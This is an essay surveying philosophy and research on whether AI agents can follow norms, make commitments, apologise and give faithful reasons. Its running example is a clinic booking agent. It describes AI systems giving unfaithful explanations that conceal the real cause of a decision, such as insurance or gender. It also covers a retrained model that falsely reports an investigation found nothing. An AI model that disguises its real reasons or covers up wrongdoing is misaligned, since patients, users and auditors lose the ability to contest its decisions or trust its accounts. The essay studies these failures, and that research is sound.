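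The demand for an alarm outside all reasoning is also doubtful. Alarms fail too, so the regress seems to show that no safeguard is perfect, which was also true of the pilot. An alarm that involves no inference also fits poorly with Sarma's account of norms as standards for situations nobody foresaw. Deciding whether a particular patient's back pain justifies an urgent mark takes judgment, and a reflex would get it wrong.

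Finally, most social norms allow exceptions when something more important is at stake. Bicchieri describes norm-followers by ranking their preferences, and a ranking lets people give up one thing for another. Most people would accept someone with chest pains pushing to the front of a queue. Sarma's requirement that boundaries never be traded away is more plausible for a few serious prohibitions, and systems that would drop those for a large enough reward are a real worry. The argument gives us a reason to test for such systems, but it doesn't prove that every trained model is one.

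### Is reliable behaviour enough?

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) sets the bar much lower. It argues that we should look at how people actually hold each other responsible. We can't see one another's motives, and we seldom ask about them unless something has gone wrong. A man who helps an old lady across the road to impress his friends gets the same thanks as one who does it out of kindness. Blame and praise work largely by conditioning. If someone watches the end of a match instead of helping a friend move house as promised, the friend's resentment stings and makes him less likely to do it again, but it doesn't teach him anything new about why promises matter.

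On Gogoshin's account, our moral responsibility practices require people to be sensitive to approval and blame, but not to moral reasons. These practices give people the capacity to behave reliably in line with their community's norms. Gogoshin calls this capacity behavioural moral agency and distinguishes it from moral autonomy, which means acting for moral reasons and which many adults may never fully achieve. A robot that behaved reliably in line with moral norms would therefore be morally responsible and a member of the moral community. It wouldn't need to feel the sting of blame, because its designers could achieve by programming what parents achieve by scolding. Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to determine whether such robots are possible.

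Such a robot could not take part in some aspects of blame, since it would feel no guilt and people would get little satisfaction from forgiving it. Gogoshin accepts this but replies that being responsible differs from being a suitable target of active blame. We already meet people who can't give us that satisfaction, and institutions could step in for them and for robots.

The argument is a useful corrective to accounts on which hardly any human being would qualify, but its standard for norm-responsiveness is too low. A ticket machine that always gives the right change conforms to a norm more reliably than most shopkeepers do, yet nobody thinks the norm guides it. If the community changed its mind about what was fair, the machine would carry on as before until someone adjusted it.

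Sensitivity to approval would improve on this, because approval usually changes when the norm does. But an agent that is sensitive only to approval will follow whoever happens to be giving it. Suppose the manager at Maria's clinic would be pleased to see more urgent marks, while the other three clinics still expect honesty. An agent trained to please will side with the manager. Bicchieri counts people who conform only because they fear sanctions as norm followers, so acting from approval and blame doesn't disqualify anyone. But these people must still know the rule and respond to what the relevant group does and demands, rather than just want to please the nearest person.

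Her definition therefore offers a testable standard between Gogoshin's and Sarma's. Gogoshin is right that we can rarely check a neighbour's motives, since we can't rerun his life with different expectations around him. But we can run the same booking agent a thousand times, separately varying what the other clinics do, what they demand and what the manager wants. An agent guided by the norm should withhold the urgent mark when the manager wants it but the other clinics would object. It should become less strict about this if the other clinics begin marking everything urgent and stop complaining about it. An agent that stayed honest even then would be following a moral rule rather than a social norm, and most patients would probably prefer such an agent.

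## Commitment and answerability

When the clinic's receptionist tells patients that urgent cases come first, she is bound by what she says, but an artificial agent that told them the same thing might not be, even if it treated every patient fairly.

### The game of giving and asking for reasons

*Making It Explicit* (1994), by the philosopher Robert Brandom, gives the most detailed account of what binds a speaker. Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which an assertion is a move that changes what the speaker and the listeners may do next.

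Heinrichs and Knell (2021), in *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?*, illustrate this with a remark about the weather. When Alice says that it will rain this afternoon, she commits herself to giving reasons if asked, and she can't then say that it will stay dry. She also licenses Bob to use her claim. He can tell Carol that they should call off the barbecue, and if Carol doubts him, he can refer her to Alice. If Bob objects that the sky looks clear and that forecasts are sometimes wrong, Alice needs better evidence, such as a satellite picture of approaching clouds. If she had none, she would lose her entitlement to the claim, and Bob could no longer rely on it.

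Each player keeps score of which claims the others are committed to and which of those they are entitled to make. The score also includes what follows from those claims. In Sparrow and Flenady's summary of Brandom, someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Some of the consequences are actions, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and running, doesn't yet mean what the words mean.

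### Five turns at the clinic

Suppose Maria asks why she lost her slot. The agent replies that the other patient is more urgent and that urgent patients come first. Maria objects that she has got worse since Sunday. The agent answers that it relied on her record, which the clinic updated on Monday. Maria writes back that Monday's entry only renews a prescription, and that she can no longer climb her stairs. The agent checks the entry and withdraws its claim that the other patient is more urgent. It promises that a nurse will ring her tonight and that the clinic won't decide who gets the slot before then.

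| After turn | The agent's commitments | Maria's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent) | Urgent patients come first. The other patient is more urgent. Moving Maria was right. | None yet |
| 2 (Maria) | The same three claims. It now owes a defence of the second. | Urgent patients come first. She has got worse since Sunday. |
| 3 (agent) | The same three claims, and that Maria's record was up to date. | The same two claims |
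| 4 (Maria) | The same four claims, but it is now entitled only to the first. | The same two claims, that Monday's entry only renews a prescription, and that she can't climb her stairs. |
| 5 (agent) | Urgent patients come first. Monday's entry left out Maria's decline. A nurse will ring tonight. The slot stays undecided until then. | The same four claims |

Maria's first objection makes a claim about her health, and because it appeals to the clinic's own rule, it also commits her to giving way if the nurse finds that the other patient is still sicker. The agent remains entitled to its claim after this objection because it has a reply. It loses that entitlement at the fourth turn, when it can't answer what she says about Monday's entry. Even then, it remains committed to the claim until it withdraws it, since failing to defend a claim doesn't amount to withdrawing it.

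Two players can also keep different scores. Maria knows from the start that she has got worse, so she may already think that the agent's rule commits it to reconsidering her case. The agent doesn't know this, so it wouldn't count reconsidering her case among its commitments. By the fifth turn the two scores largely agree. The promise then gives Maria a licence, as Alice's remark gave one to Bob. She can ask her sister, who drives her, to keep Tuesday morning free, and if her sister asks why, Maria can refer her to the clinic.

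### When the agent forgets

Suppose no nurse calls. Maria writes again at nine, and the agent starts a new conversation that contains no record of the promise. Or she phones, and another copy of the same model tells her that the clinic fills its slots in order of booking.

Forgetting a commitment doesn't cancel it. People are still bound by promises they forget, partly because somebody else remembers them. But a friend who is reminded of a promise will usually recognise it or have some ground for disputing it, whereas an agent without a record has only Maria's word. If she pastes in the earlier message, the agent may well honour it, but it might equally honour a message she had invented. If it accepts whatever commitments she reports, it isn't keeping score of them itself.

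The second copy makes it unclear who the player is. If each conversation is a separate player, the two copies contradict each other only as two strangers might, and the one that made the promise is gone. If the model itself is a single player, it has commitments to everyone who has ever used it. Many of those commitments are incompatible, and no one could keep its score.

It makes more sense to treat the clinic as the player. Maria takes herself to be dealing with the clinic, and the clinic can look up what its software told her. If two human receptionists had contradicted each other, we would expect the clinic to sort it out. On this reading the commitments in the table belong to the clinic, and the agent was only its means of acquiring them.

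### Moves without a player

Several philosophers think, roughly, that no current machine is a player in the game of giving and asking for reasons, although its output can work as a move in that game.

Heinrichs and Knell observe that people readily treat a computer system's output as a claim to knowledge. A customer might explain her choice of book by saying that Amazon recommended it, much as she would cite a friend. A neural network trained on 129,450 clinical images matched 21 dermatologists at classifying skin lesions, and if it were on your phone, you would probably believe it when it classified a mole as harmless. But a bookseller can tell you more about a book and hear what you thought of it afterwards, and a recommendation system can't. They think this difference makes some people uneasy, because the systems seem to make claims without taking on any duty to defend them. They conclude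 that the systems are very complex tools. People also talk of what a thermometer "says" without supposing that it has made a commitment.

Language models have made part of this argument out of date, because one can ask a model why it recommended a book, object to the answer and get a better one. Heinrichs and Knell considered whether conversation might be enough, and they report that Brandom himself finds Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, quite appropriate. They are more doubtful, because much conversation consists of pleasantries rather than reasons, and because they think a player must understand itself as standing in normative relations to others. They admit that nobody knows exactly which capacities this takes or how to detect them, and that machines may have them one day. One needs a further argument to exclude current language models.

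Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything, because asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and machines can't be responsible for what they do. The "responsibility gap" is the worry that when a machine does harm, nobody may be properly to blame. They argue that this gap brings with it a "testimony gap", because when a machine produces a sentence, nobody may have told you anything.

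They compare a model's output to the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which has learned to say "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as you could from a photocell's signal. But the parrot hasn't applied a concept, and it isn't committed to the claim that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

Sparrow and Flenady point to remorse and punishment to explain why machines can't be responsible. We distinguish remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by a person's face and tone of voice, and they ask what it could mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They add that their argument needs only the widely shared conclusion that machines are not moral agents, not this explanation for it.

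That conclusion may not follow, because "responsible" could mean different things in the two premises. A five-year-old can tell you that the cat is in the garden. You can ask her how she knows, and she will take it back if the cat walks in from the kitchen. Yet few people would hold her morally responsible in the full sense that philosophers deny to machines. If she can make assertions, then making them doesn't require full moral agency, and the consensus that machines lack such agency doesn't settle whether they can make them too.

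The parrot comparison is also weaker than it used to be. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured and can't also be green, but they reply that it couldn't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. AI agents now act on what they write, and the clinic's agent can keep Maria's slot open after promising to. This doesn't affect the claim about being held responsible, but that claim only repeats the premise about responsibility.

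*Asymmetric Communication* makes a more radical argument, which doesn't depend on what machines can do. It describes exchanges between people and language models by three conditions:

- Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness.
- Only human participants bear commitments and accountability.
- An output has practical standing only if people take it up.

According to the paper, all of this still holds for more capable models, but is easier to forget. When a chatbot invents a fact, for example, it produces a sentence it was never entitled to rather than forming a false belief. The reader mistakes that sentence for a claim someone stands behind. Similarly, if two clinics' agents settle overnight who will use the scanner, their messages don't count as an agreement unless people are involved at some stage.

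On this account, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice whose members can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. No test of behaviour could show that a system occupies this position, just as knowing the law doesn't make anyone a judge. The paper denies that artificial systems could acquire such a position by becoming more capable, but leaves open whether future institutions could give them one.

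If people confer this standing, however, they presumably have grounds for doing so. Brandom's example, which Sparrow and Flenady relay, is the status of a good chess player. You have it only if players whom you regard as good also regard you as good, and they judge you by how you play. If people could confer standing on anything they liked, the town council could give the clinic's agent this standing by passing a motion. If that would be a mistake, something about the agent must make it one, and then its capacities matter after all. They might be necessary but not sufficient for the standing, as a judge's capacities are for being a judge.

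Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models lack an internal capacity that moral responsibility requires, the ability to bear commitments. On this account, an agent can bear commitments only if its thoughts mean something to the agent itself and it can regard its actions as its own. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer. They may give different replies to the same message, but Keshet does not count this as choosing, because the differences come only from the random draw that picks each token.

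Keshet is right about the draw, but this doesn't show that models make no choices. The draw comes at the end of a long computation, and any weighing of reasons would happen before it. Developers can also switch the randomness off, and the model will still write a reply. Much of the rest of the argument concludes that models can't recognise reasons or undertake commitments because they learn by predicting text. Sarma's argument from training to decision-making had the same weakness.

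Keshet's most useful example is a model whose output states in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justifies breaking them, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs". We can test whether a model has this capacity by showing it both answers. People also praise promise-keeping and later excuse themselves for breaking a promise, but when a friend points out the conflict, we expect them to give up one position or explain the difference. Researchers have measured how stable models' positions are in such cases.

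### Saying sorry

Apologies are a harder case than assertions, because someone who apologises answers for what she did as well as for what she says. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, tried telling Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Although it had no information about that answer, Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that it would like to know what the topic had been.

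Magnus and colleagues compare such replies to a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers waiting. The other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, for which he lists twelve features. The person apologising acknowledges the facts and each of the harms, names the moral principles that make them wrong, and conveys the apology to the victim. She shares those principles, is responsible for the wrong, accepts that responsibility, and treats the victim as a moral agent. She unconditionally regrets what she did, has the right intentions and emotions, and commits herself to reform and redress.

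The clinic's agent could manage several of these tonight. It could tell Maria what went wrong and name the principle it broke. Instead of regretting "any inconvenience", it could admit that it left a sick woman waiting. It could commit to reform only if something from this conversation affected how it treats the next patient. There is little reason to think it would feel guilt or sorrow.

Smith's list describes an ideal, and many genuine human apologies fall short of it. Magnus and colleagues therefore need other arguments for their claim that chatbots can't apologise at all. They argue that an apology requires first-person attitudes, and that a model doesn't acquire these by learning to write "I" from other people's sentences. They also argue that apologies repair relationships, which only beings that can deliberately change how they act can do. When Magnus and colleagues were writing, many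 chatbots kept nothing from a conversation after the user closed the window. Chatbots also tended to apologise for any grievance, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

They also consider whether we could just pretend that chatbots tell us things or apologise. If a friend points out a star by telling you to look up from Orion's belt, you can find it without believing that there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, pretending that a chatbot has told us something can help us learn about the world. But they argue that pretending it has apologised usually teaches us only about an imaginary speaker who is sorry. They allow that a chatbot's apologies would carry information if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

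Developers could address several of these faults. An agent that checked whether it had made a mistake before apologising, and then didn't repeat the mistake with other patients, would give Maria part of what people want from an apology. A reliable change in the agent's behaviour will be enough if she wants the clinic to stop relying on uninformative records, but if she wants someone to care about what happened to her, she will have to hear from the manager.

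### A test for commitments

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks that machines can have commitments and that we can test for them without first discovering whether machines have beliefs or feelings. Every system has limits, such as a small memory, little time or misleading information. A system is "resource-rational" if it pursues its goal as well as anything with the same limits could in the same surroundings. The tester changes the limits and checks whether the system stays resource-rational by changing its methods. If it does, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment to that goal.

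The clinic could test the agent's commitment to seeing the sickest patients first. It could hide half of Maria's record, insert a false note that she has recovered, or give the agent much less time. It could also make the task easier by giving the agent a direct line to the nurse. A committed agent would ask Maria for the missing information, doubt the note if she contradicted it, and use the line to the nurse, whereas an uncommitted agent would keep ranking patients by whatever was left in the file.

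Commitments come in degrees on this account. Let *F*(A) be the set of limits under which system A stops doing its best, and *F*(B) the same for system B. A is more strongly committed than B if *F*(A) is a proper subset of *F*(B), meaning that B stops under every limit that stops A and under at least one more. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who eats it when starving or when refusing would be awkward. If one vegan eats meat only when starving and another only when refusing would be awkward, neither counts as more committed under this definition.

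Fleig-Goldstein finds weak commitments in existing language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would often give in when a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, whereas its successor GPT-4 held to 6. But some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another. To fail once doesn't show that a system lacks a commitment. It matters more what caused the failure, and mainly whether the system could have overcome that cause:

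| Kind of limit | Example: a driver misses a speed-limit sign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Another car was overtaking dangerously | Wrong, but not to blame |
| Forgivable | The driver was upset about work | Wrong and to blame, but still competent |
| Competence-undermining | The driver was drunk, and does it again twice | Not competent, and should lose the licence |

Fleig-Goldstein suggests that a model that can't correct an error after someone points it out may belong in the last row. Fleig-Goldstein also argues that people will have to make new decisions about how to classify the stranger failings of machines, such as losing track of the middle of a long conversation.

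Fleig-Goldstein's test improves on asking a machine what it is committed to, but it measures how firmly a system holds to a goal, whereas a commitment in Brandom's game is something other people may hold the system to. In Brandom's game, a swindler who borrows money and promises to repay it is committed to repaying it from that moment, even if he never intends to try. Fleig-Goldstein's test would find no such commitment. Conversely, Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster that ordered more bread when it ran out would be committed to making toast, and that even a stream flowing round a rock might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill, although neither owes anybody anything.

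The test could still help people decide whether to confer standing on a system, although passing it wouldn't confer that standing automatically. We soon stop taking promises from someone who never tries to keep them, and people could sensibly rely on the word of an agent that did well on the test when the goal was keeping its word. The test could therefore provide the grounds that *Asymmetric Communication* seems to need for conferring standing.

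### Memory, a record and something to lose

Suppose the clinic rebuilds its agent so that all the copies share a record of what each has told patients, and none forgets a promise or unknowingly contradicts another. The clinic publishes how many promises the agent keeps. Whenever the agent breaks several in a month, it loses permission to move appointments, and it has learned to break fewer as a result.

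This would remove the problems of forgetting and of contradictory copies. Patients could challenge the agent, the clinic could sanction it, and it would lose its entitlements, at least in the sense that it could do less afterwards. *Asymmetric Communication* defines the position of a player in these terms. Sparrow and Flenady would object that the sanction isn't a punishment, since punishment involves suffering and we can't tell whether a machine suffers.

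Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), also make vulnerability central. They locate the responsibility gap in the fact that people are vulnerable in their dealings with AI systems in ways that the systems are not. They argue that a lack of knowledge and control can't be what makes responsibility for machines especially difficult, because people often lack full knowledge and control of what they themselves do.

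Vulnerability could matter because it gives other people influence over a speaker. Someone who might lose her job, or might not be believed next time, has a motive to be careful. Chai and Railton's comparison with companies suggests that this kind of vulnerability doesn't require feelings.

Vulnerability also makes the relationship mutual. The receptionist who answers Maria could be ill herself one day, and Maria's anger can hurt her. Taking away an agent's permissions does not put it in that position. It also would not make the agent recognise Maria's authority to demand an answer, as Darwall requires.

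A shared memory, a public record and effective sanctions might well be enough for an agent to make claims and promises in a limited job such as managing bookings. People could keep track of its commitments and reasonably rely on it, much as they do with a company. Accepting blame and apologising seem to require the other kind of vulnerability, and there is no good evidence that any current system has it. Even for bookings, there is a risk that a clinic would be content for its patients to punish the software and leave the management alone.

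### Who answers in the meantime

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only human beings can be responsible, and asks to whom they are responsible. Discussions of responsibility usually focus on the agent who acts. Coeckelbergh adds the "patient", anyone whom the action affects and who may therefore demand reasons for it. A judge who lengthens a prison sentence on the advice of a program she can't explain doesn't properly know what she is doing, and she can't answer the prisoner. Tools that make a program's workings easier to follow are valuable mainly because they help people like her answer the people affected.

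It can be difficult to tell who owes the answer. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the candidates included the software's developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that regulated such cars. Hardware can add to the confusion, as when a faulty sensor feeds bad data to a sound program. Some systems, such as those for missile defence and high-frequency trading, act so fast that it is always too late to ask why. Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow that degree of automation.

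The person who has to answer for a machine's claim may also be unable to defend it. Heinrichs and Knell describe a doctor whose system reports that a patient has a disease, though there was no clinical sign of it. She ought to pass on the diagnosis, but she can't fully defend it because she can't check it. Sparrow and Flenady say that someone must vouch for the machine in such cases, and that "the machine said so" can at most excuse that person, not justify the claim. They don't require this person to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably over time. But the community can always withdraw its permission to rely on the machine, just as later judges can overturn an earlier ruling. It is also unjust to make someone vouch for a system she can't check.

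In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) argues that we lose something if we always turn to a human to answer for a device. People deal with devices every day but hardly ever with the engineers behind them, and not knowing why the devices do things can leave people feeling cut off from the world around them. Tigard therefore proposes that designers make some devices able to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. If an elderly woman asks why her lights have dimmed, her robotic assistant could tell her that she sleeps better when the night settings start at seven. A music app could tell a user that a record label had paid for its recommendation. Such answers needn't be full technical explanations, because sometimes a person only wants an acknowledgement.

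Tigard doesn't claim that these devices would be moral agents, and warns that they might deceive people. With that caveat, the proposal fits well with Coeckelbergh's. The woman can ask her assistant about the lights, and if she dislikes the answer, she can turn them back on. Maria could start by asking the booking agent, but if its answer is unsatisfactory, she needs someone with the authority to overrule it. The asymmetry that Vallor and Vierkant describe is another reason to direct her demand to the people behind the system, because they have something at stake if they answer badly.

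Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, goes further than Tigard and argues that people may be entitled to demand an explanation from a robot itself. In one of his cases, a robot leads a discussion in a care home and reveals things that a resident called Tom had told it in confidence. Kropf argues that Tom may demand an explanation from the robot, as he could from another resident, because it has affected his interests in the same way. It doesn't matter that the robot didn't mean to hurt him. If someone pushes a nurse into you and you spill hot coffee on yourself, you can still ask the nurse what happened, even though she didn't mean to bump into you.

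Kropf separates being answerable in this sense from being accountable, which would make the robot a proper target of blame. Champagne and Tonkens deny that robots can be answerable, since they feel no pain and punishing them makes no sense. Kropf replies that this shows only that robots aren't accountable. In his view, a morally good answer has to appeal to standards that others could accept, and it has to be sincere. He thinks that robots can meet the first requirement, because people program standards into them. But he concedes that they can be sincere only in the minimal sense that what they say reliably reflects the processes that guide their actions.

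The distinction is sound, but Tom probably doesn't gain much from it. Kropf counts the robot's displayed words "I didn't mean to make you angry" as an answer. Tom probably wants to know whether the robot still has his secrets, who else can get at them and whether it will repeat them tomorrow. The robot might be able to tell him whether it still has them, but only the care home or the manufacturer can guarantee that it won't repeat them.

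We may not be able to assume even minimal sincerity. Kropf thinks we can rule out deliberate deception by such robots, on ethical and technical grounds. But a robot that runs on a language model could give Tom a fluent and plausible but wrong account of why it spoke, without intending to deceive him. Whether he should believe it depends on how closely a model's stated reasons match what produced its behaviour.

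## Stated reasons and the reasons acted on

Suppose the other patient's case really was more urgent than Maria's, and the clinic's agent tells her so. This is a good reason for the change, and the clinic's policy supports it. But the agent in fact moved Maria because the other patient has private insurance and Maria doesn't. If Maria had been the one with private insurance, she would have kept her slot.

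The message still justifies the outcome. A manager who reviewed the booking could let it stand because of the other patient's urgency, and urgency would then be the manager's reason. But the message doesn't justify what the agent did, because urgency played no part in that. Maria will probably rely on the message anyway. She might ask her doctor for a letter saying she has got worse, although no letter could help her, and she will expect to keep her slot the next time she is the sicker of the two.

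The message is unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it states don't match what produced the agent's decision. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason. If the agent had told Maria that it favors insured patients, she could at least have objected to the real reason for its decision.

### Changing the reason

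One way to find out whether a stated reason did any work is to change it and see whether the decision changes too. Let *D* be the decision to move Maria and *R* the stated reason, that the other patient is more urgent. Then:

effect of *R* = P(*D* | *R*) − P(*D* | *R* removed or reversed)

Here P(*D* | *R*) is the probability of the decision when the reason is present and everything else about the case stays the same. An effect near zero suggests the stated reason made no difference. The tester then repeats the test for considerations the agent didn't mention.

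The numbers in this table are invented. The clinic runs its agent 100 times on each of four versions of the case.

| More urgent patient | Patient with private insurance | Runs in which the agent moves Maria | Reason it usually gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other patient | The other patient | 92 | The other patient is more urgent |
| Maria | The other patient | 88 | The other patient has waited longer |
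| The other patient | Maria | 14 | Maria booked first |
| Maria | Maria | 10 | Maria is more urgent |

Reversing urgency lowers the probability of the decision only from 0.92 to 0.88. Reversing insurance lowers it to 0.14, yet none of the 400 explanations mentions insurance. Each cites whatever respectable fact supports the decision.

The fourth version is needed because urgency or insurance alone might be enough for the agent to move Maria. Suppose it had moved her in 92 runs of each of the first three versions but in only 5 of the fourth. A tester who changed only one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

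Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of test into a measure that covers every factor in a question. For a factor *C* with actual value *c*, they define its causal effect as

CE(*C*) = the average, over alternative values *c*′, of KL(P(*Y* | *c*′) ‖ P(*Y* | *c*))

where *Y* is the model's answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They also estimate how often the model's explanations cite each factor. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities, so it is high when explanations often cite the factors with large effects and seldom cite the others. In the clinic example, the causal effect is about 0.01 for urgency and 1.78 for insurance, but the explanations cite only urgency. The correlation is −1, although with just two factors it could only have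 been 1 or −1.

### Influences that explanations leave out

This line of research goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). As *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts, they found that suggesting a wrong answer to a model, or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, could change its answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

In an example that resembles the clinic's, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In one explanation, it now cited her age in her favour, as a sign of experience. No explanation in either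 version mentioned gender.

More recent models do better than this example suggests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, once without its explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

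(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that models from other families gave for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage is small, but it suggests that models draw on some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

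But an explanation can help people predict decisions without giving the real reason. If most of the clinic's insured patients were also urgent cases, people could predict the agent's bookings quite well from what it said about urgency. Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas, averaging 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Since GPT-5.2 did not follow its stated principle after the swap, that principle probably did not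 decide its first choice.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

Rastogi (2026) tested models' stated reasons in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*. Models often give a fact missing from an option's description as their reason for rejecting it, so Rastogi supplied the fact and asked again.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had to say which of two films' directors died later. It saw short profiles of six films, chose one, and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010 and asked again in a fresh conversation, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. An irrelevant sentence about Chilean football had no such effect, and neither sentence changed the choice when Rastogi added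 it to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned. The stated reason seems to have influenced the model's choice, though it was a poor reason, since *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question.

Results across many such cases were mixed. When three models chose among four options, adding the missing fact led them to choose the rejected option in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. This difference remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for making twelve comparisons. But the two sentences had the same effect in more than nine-tenths of the roughly 380 cases, and three other models showed no reliable difference. When the original three models had six options, the clearest result was that adding the irrelevant sentence led them to choose the option they had rejected by name more often than one they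 had never mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. Any change to the runner-up's profile may therefore alter some choices, whatever the added sentence is about.

A failure to switch doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. An employer might truthfully say that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and, after learning that he had some, still prefer someone else. A switch is more informative, but the missing facts also read more naturally where they were inserted than the irrelevant ones did. The main effect was weaker in the cases where the two were closest in naturalness. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. About a third of their specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

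The first version of the scoring program sometimes recorded an option as the model's choice when the model had just rejected it. Uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

### Moral language and moral choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* whether models' moral explanations fit their choices. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. Another model sorted the reasoning into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to abstract principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training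 has taught the models to sound morally mature.

The stage of a model's reasoning was fairly strongly associated with the action it chose (0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often combined high-stage arguments with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of a lower stage. This mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning.

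A mismatch between the Kohlberg stage of an argument and the "stage" of an action may be weak evidence of whether the argument produced the action. Kohlberg graded people on their reasoning rather than their choices, because someone at any stage might conclude that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. Speaking in principles also doesn't show that the principles have no effect on the action. Testing that would require changing the facts the principles depend on, as Mayne and colleagues did when they swapped the men and women.

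In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned, or further trained, three open models of 9 to 12 billion parameters using everyday norms of fairness drawn from Reddit discussions. They trained one version of each model on the norms themselves and another on cynical reversals of them. They then presented all the versions with dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had intervened to favour someone.

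Human coders classified the reasons the models gave. The original Llama model cited safety rules in 40% of cases and moral norms in another 40%, while the version trained on the reversed norms cited self-interest in 85%. In the case of the executives, the original model revealed the truth for the sake of fairness, while the retrained version said that the investigation had found nothing, to avoid "reputational damage". Instructions had an equally large effect. When the researchers told the retrained model to be honest and fair, it gave only moral reasons, and when they gave the original model a contrary instruction, it cited self-interest 85% of the time. Qwen, another model, was less affected by the retraining and still gave mostly moral reasons.

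So a model's stated reasons carry information about how its developers trained and instructed it. But the study doesn't show that the reasons drove the actions, since the training could have changed both separately. Nguyen and colleagues think a log of stated reasons is useful even if the model composes them afterwards, because holding someone accountable means judging the account they give. That works when the account reveals the problem, as it did here. But at Maria's clinic, an auditor could read a year of messages about urgency and never learn about the insurance. Their results add to this worry. On a larger set of everyday situations, 63% of the retrained Llama's responses broke the norm but were perfectly consistent with the rule the model stated, and the researchers point out that a coherent account is harder to contest than a muddled one.

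### Training a model to mention what moved it

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train faithfulness directly. They made small changes to questions and checked whether the model's answer changed. Suppose a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take the credit, a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

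Let *I* be 1 if the added word changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The model earned a reward of 1 when *M* = *I* and 0 otherwise, so it couldn't do well by always mentioning the word or never mentioning it. The measure of faithfulness is the correlation between *I* and *M* across a set of questions.

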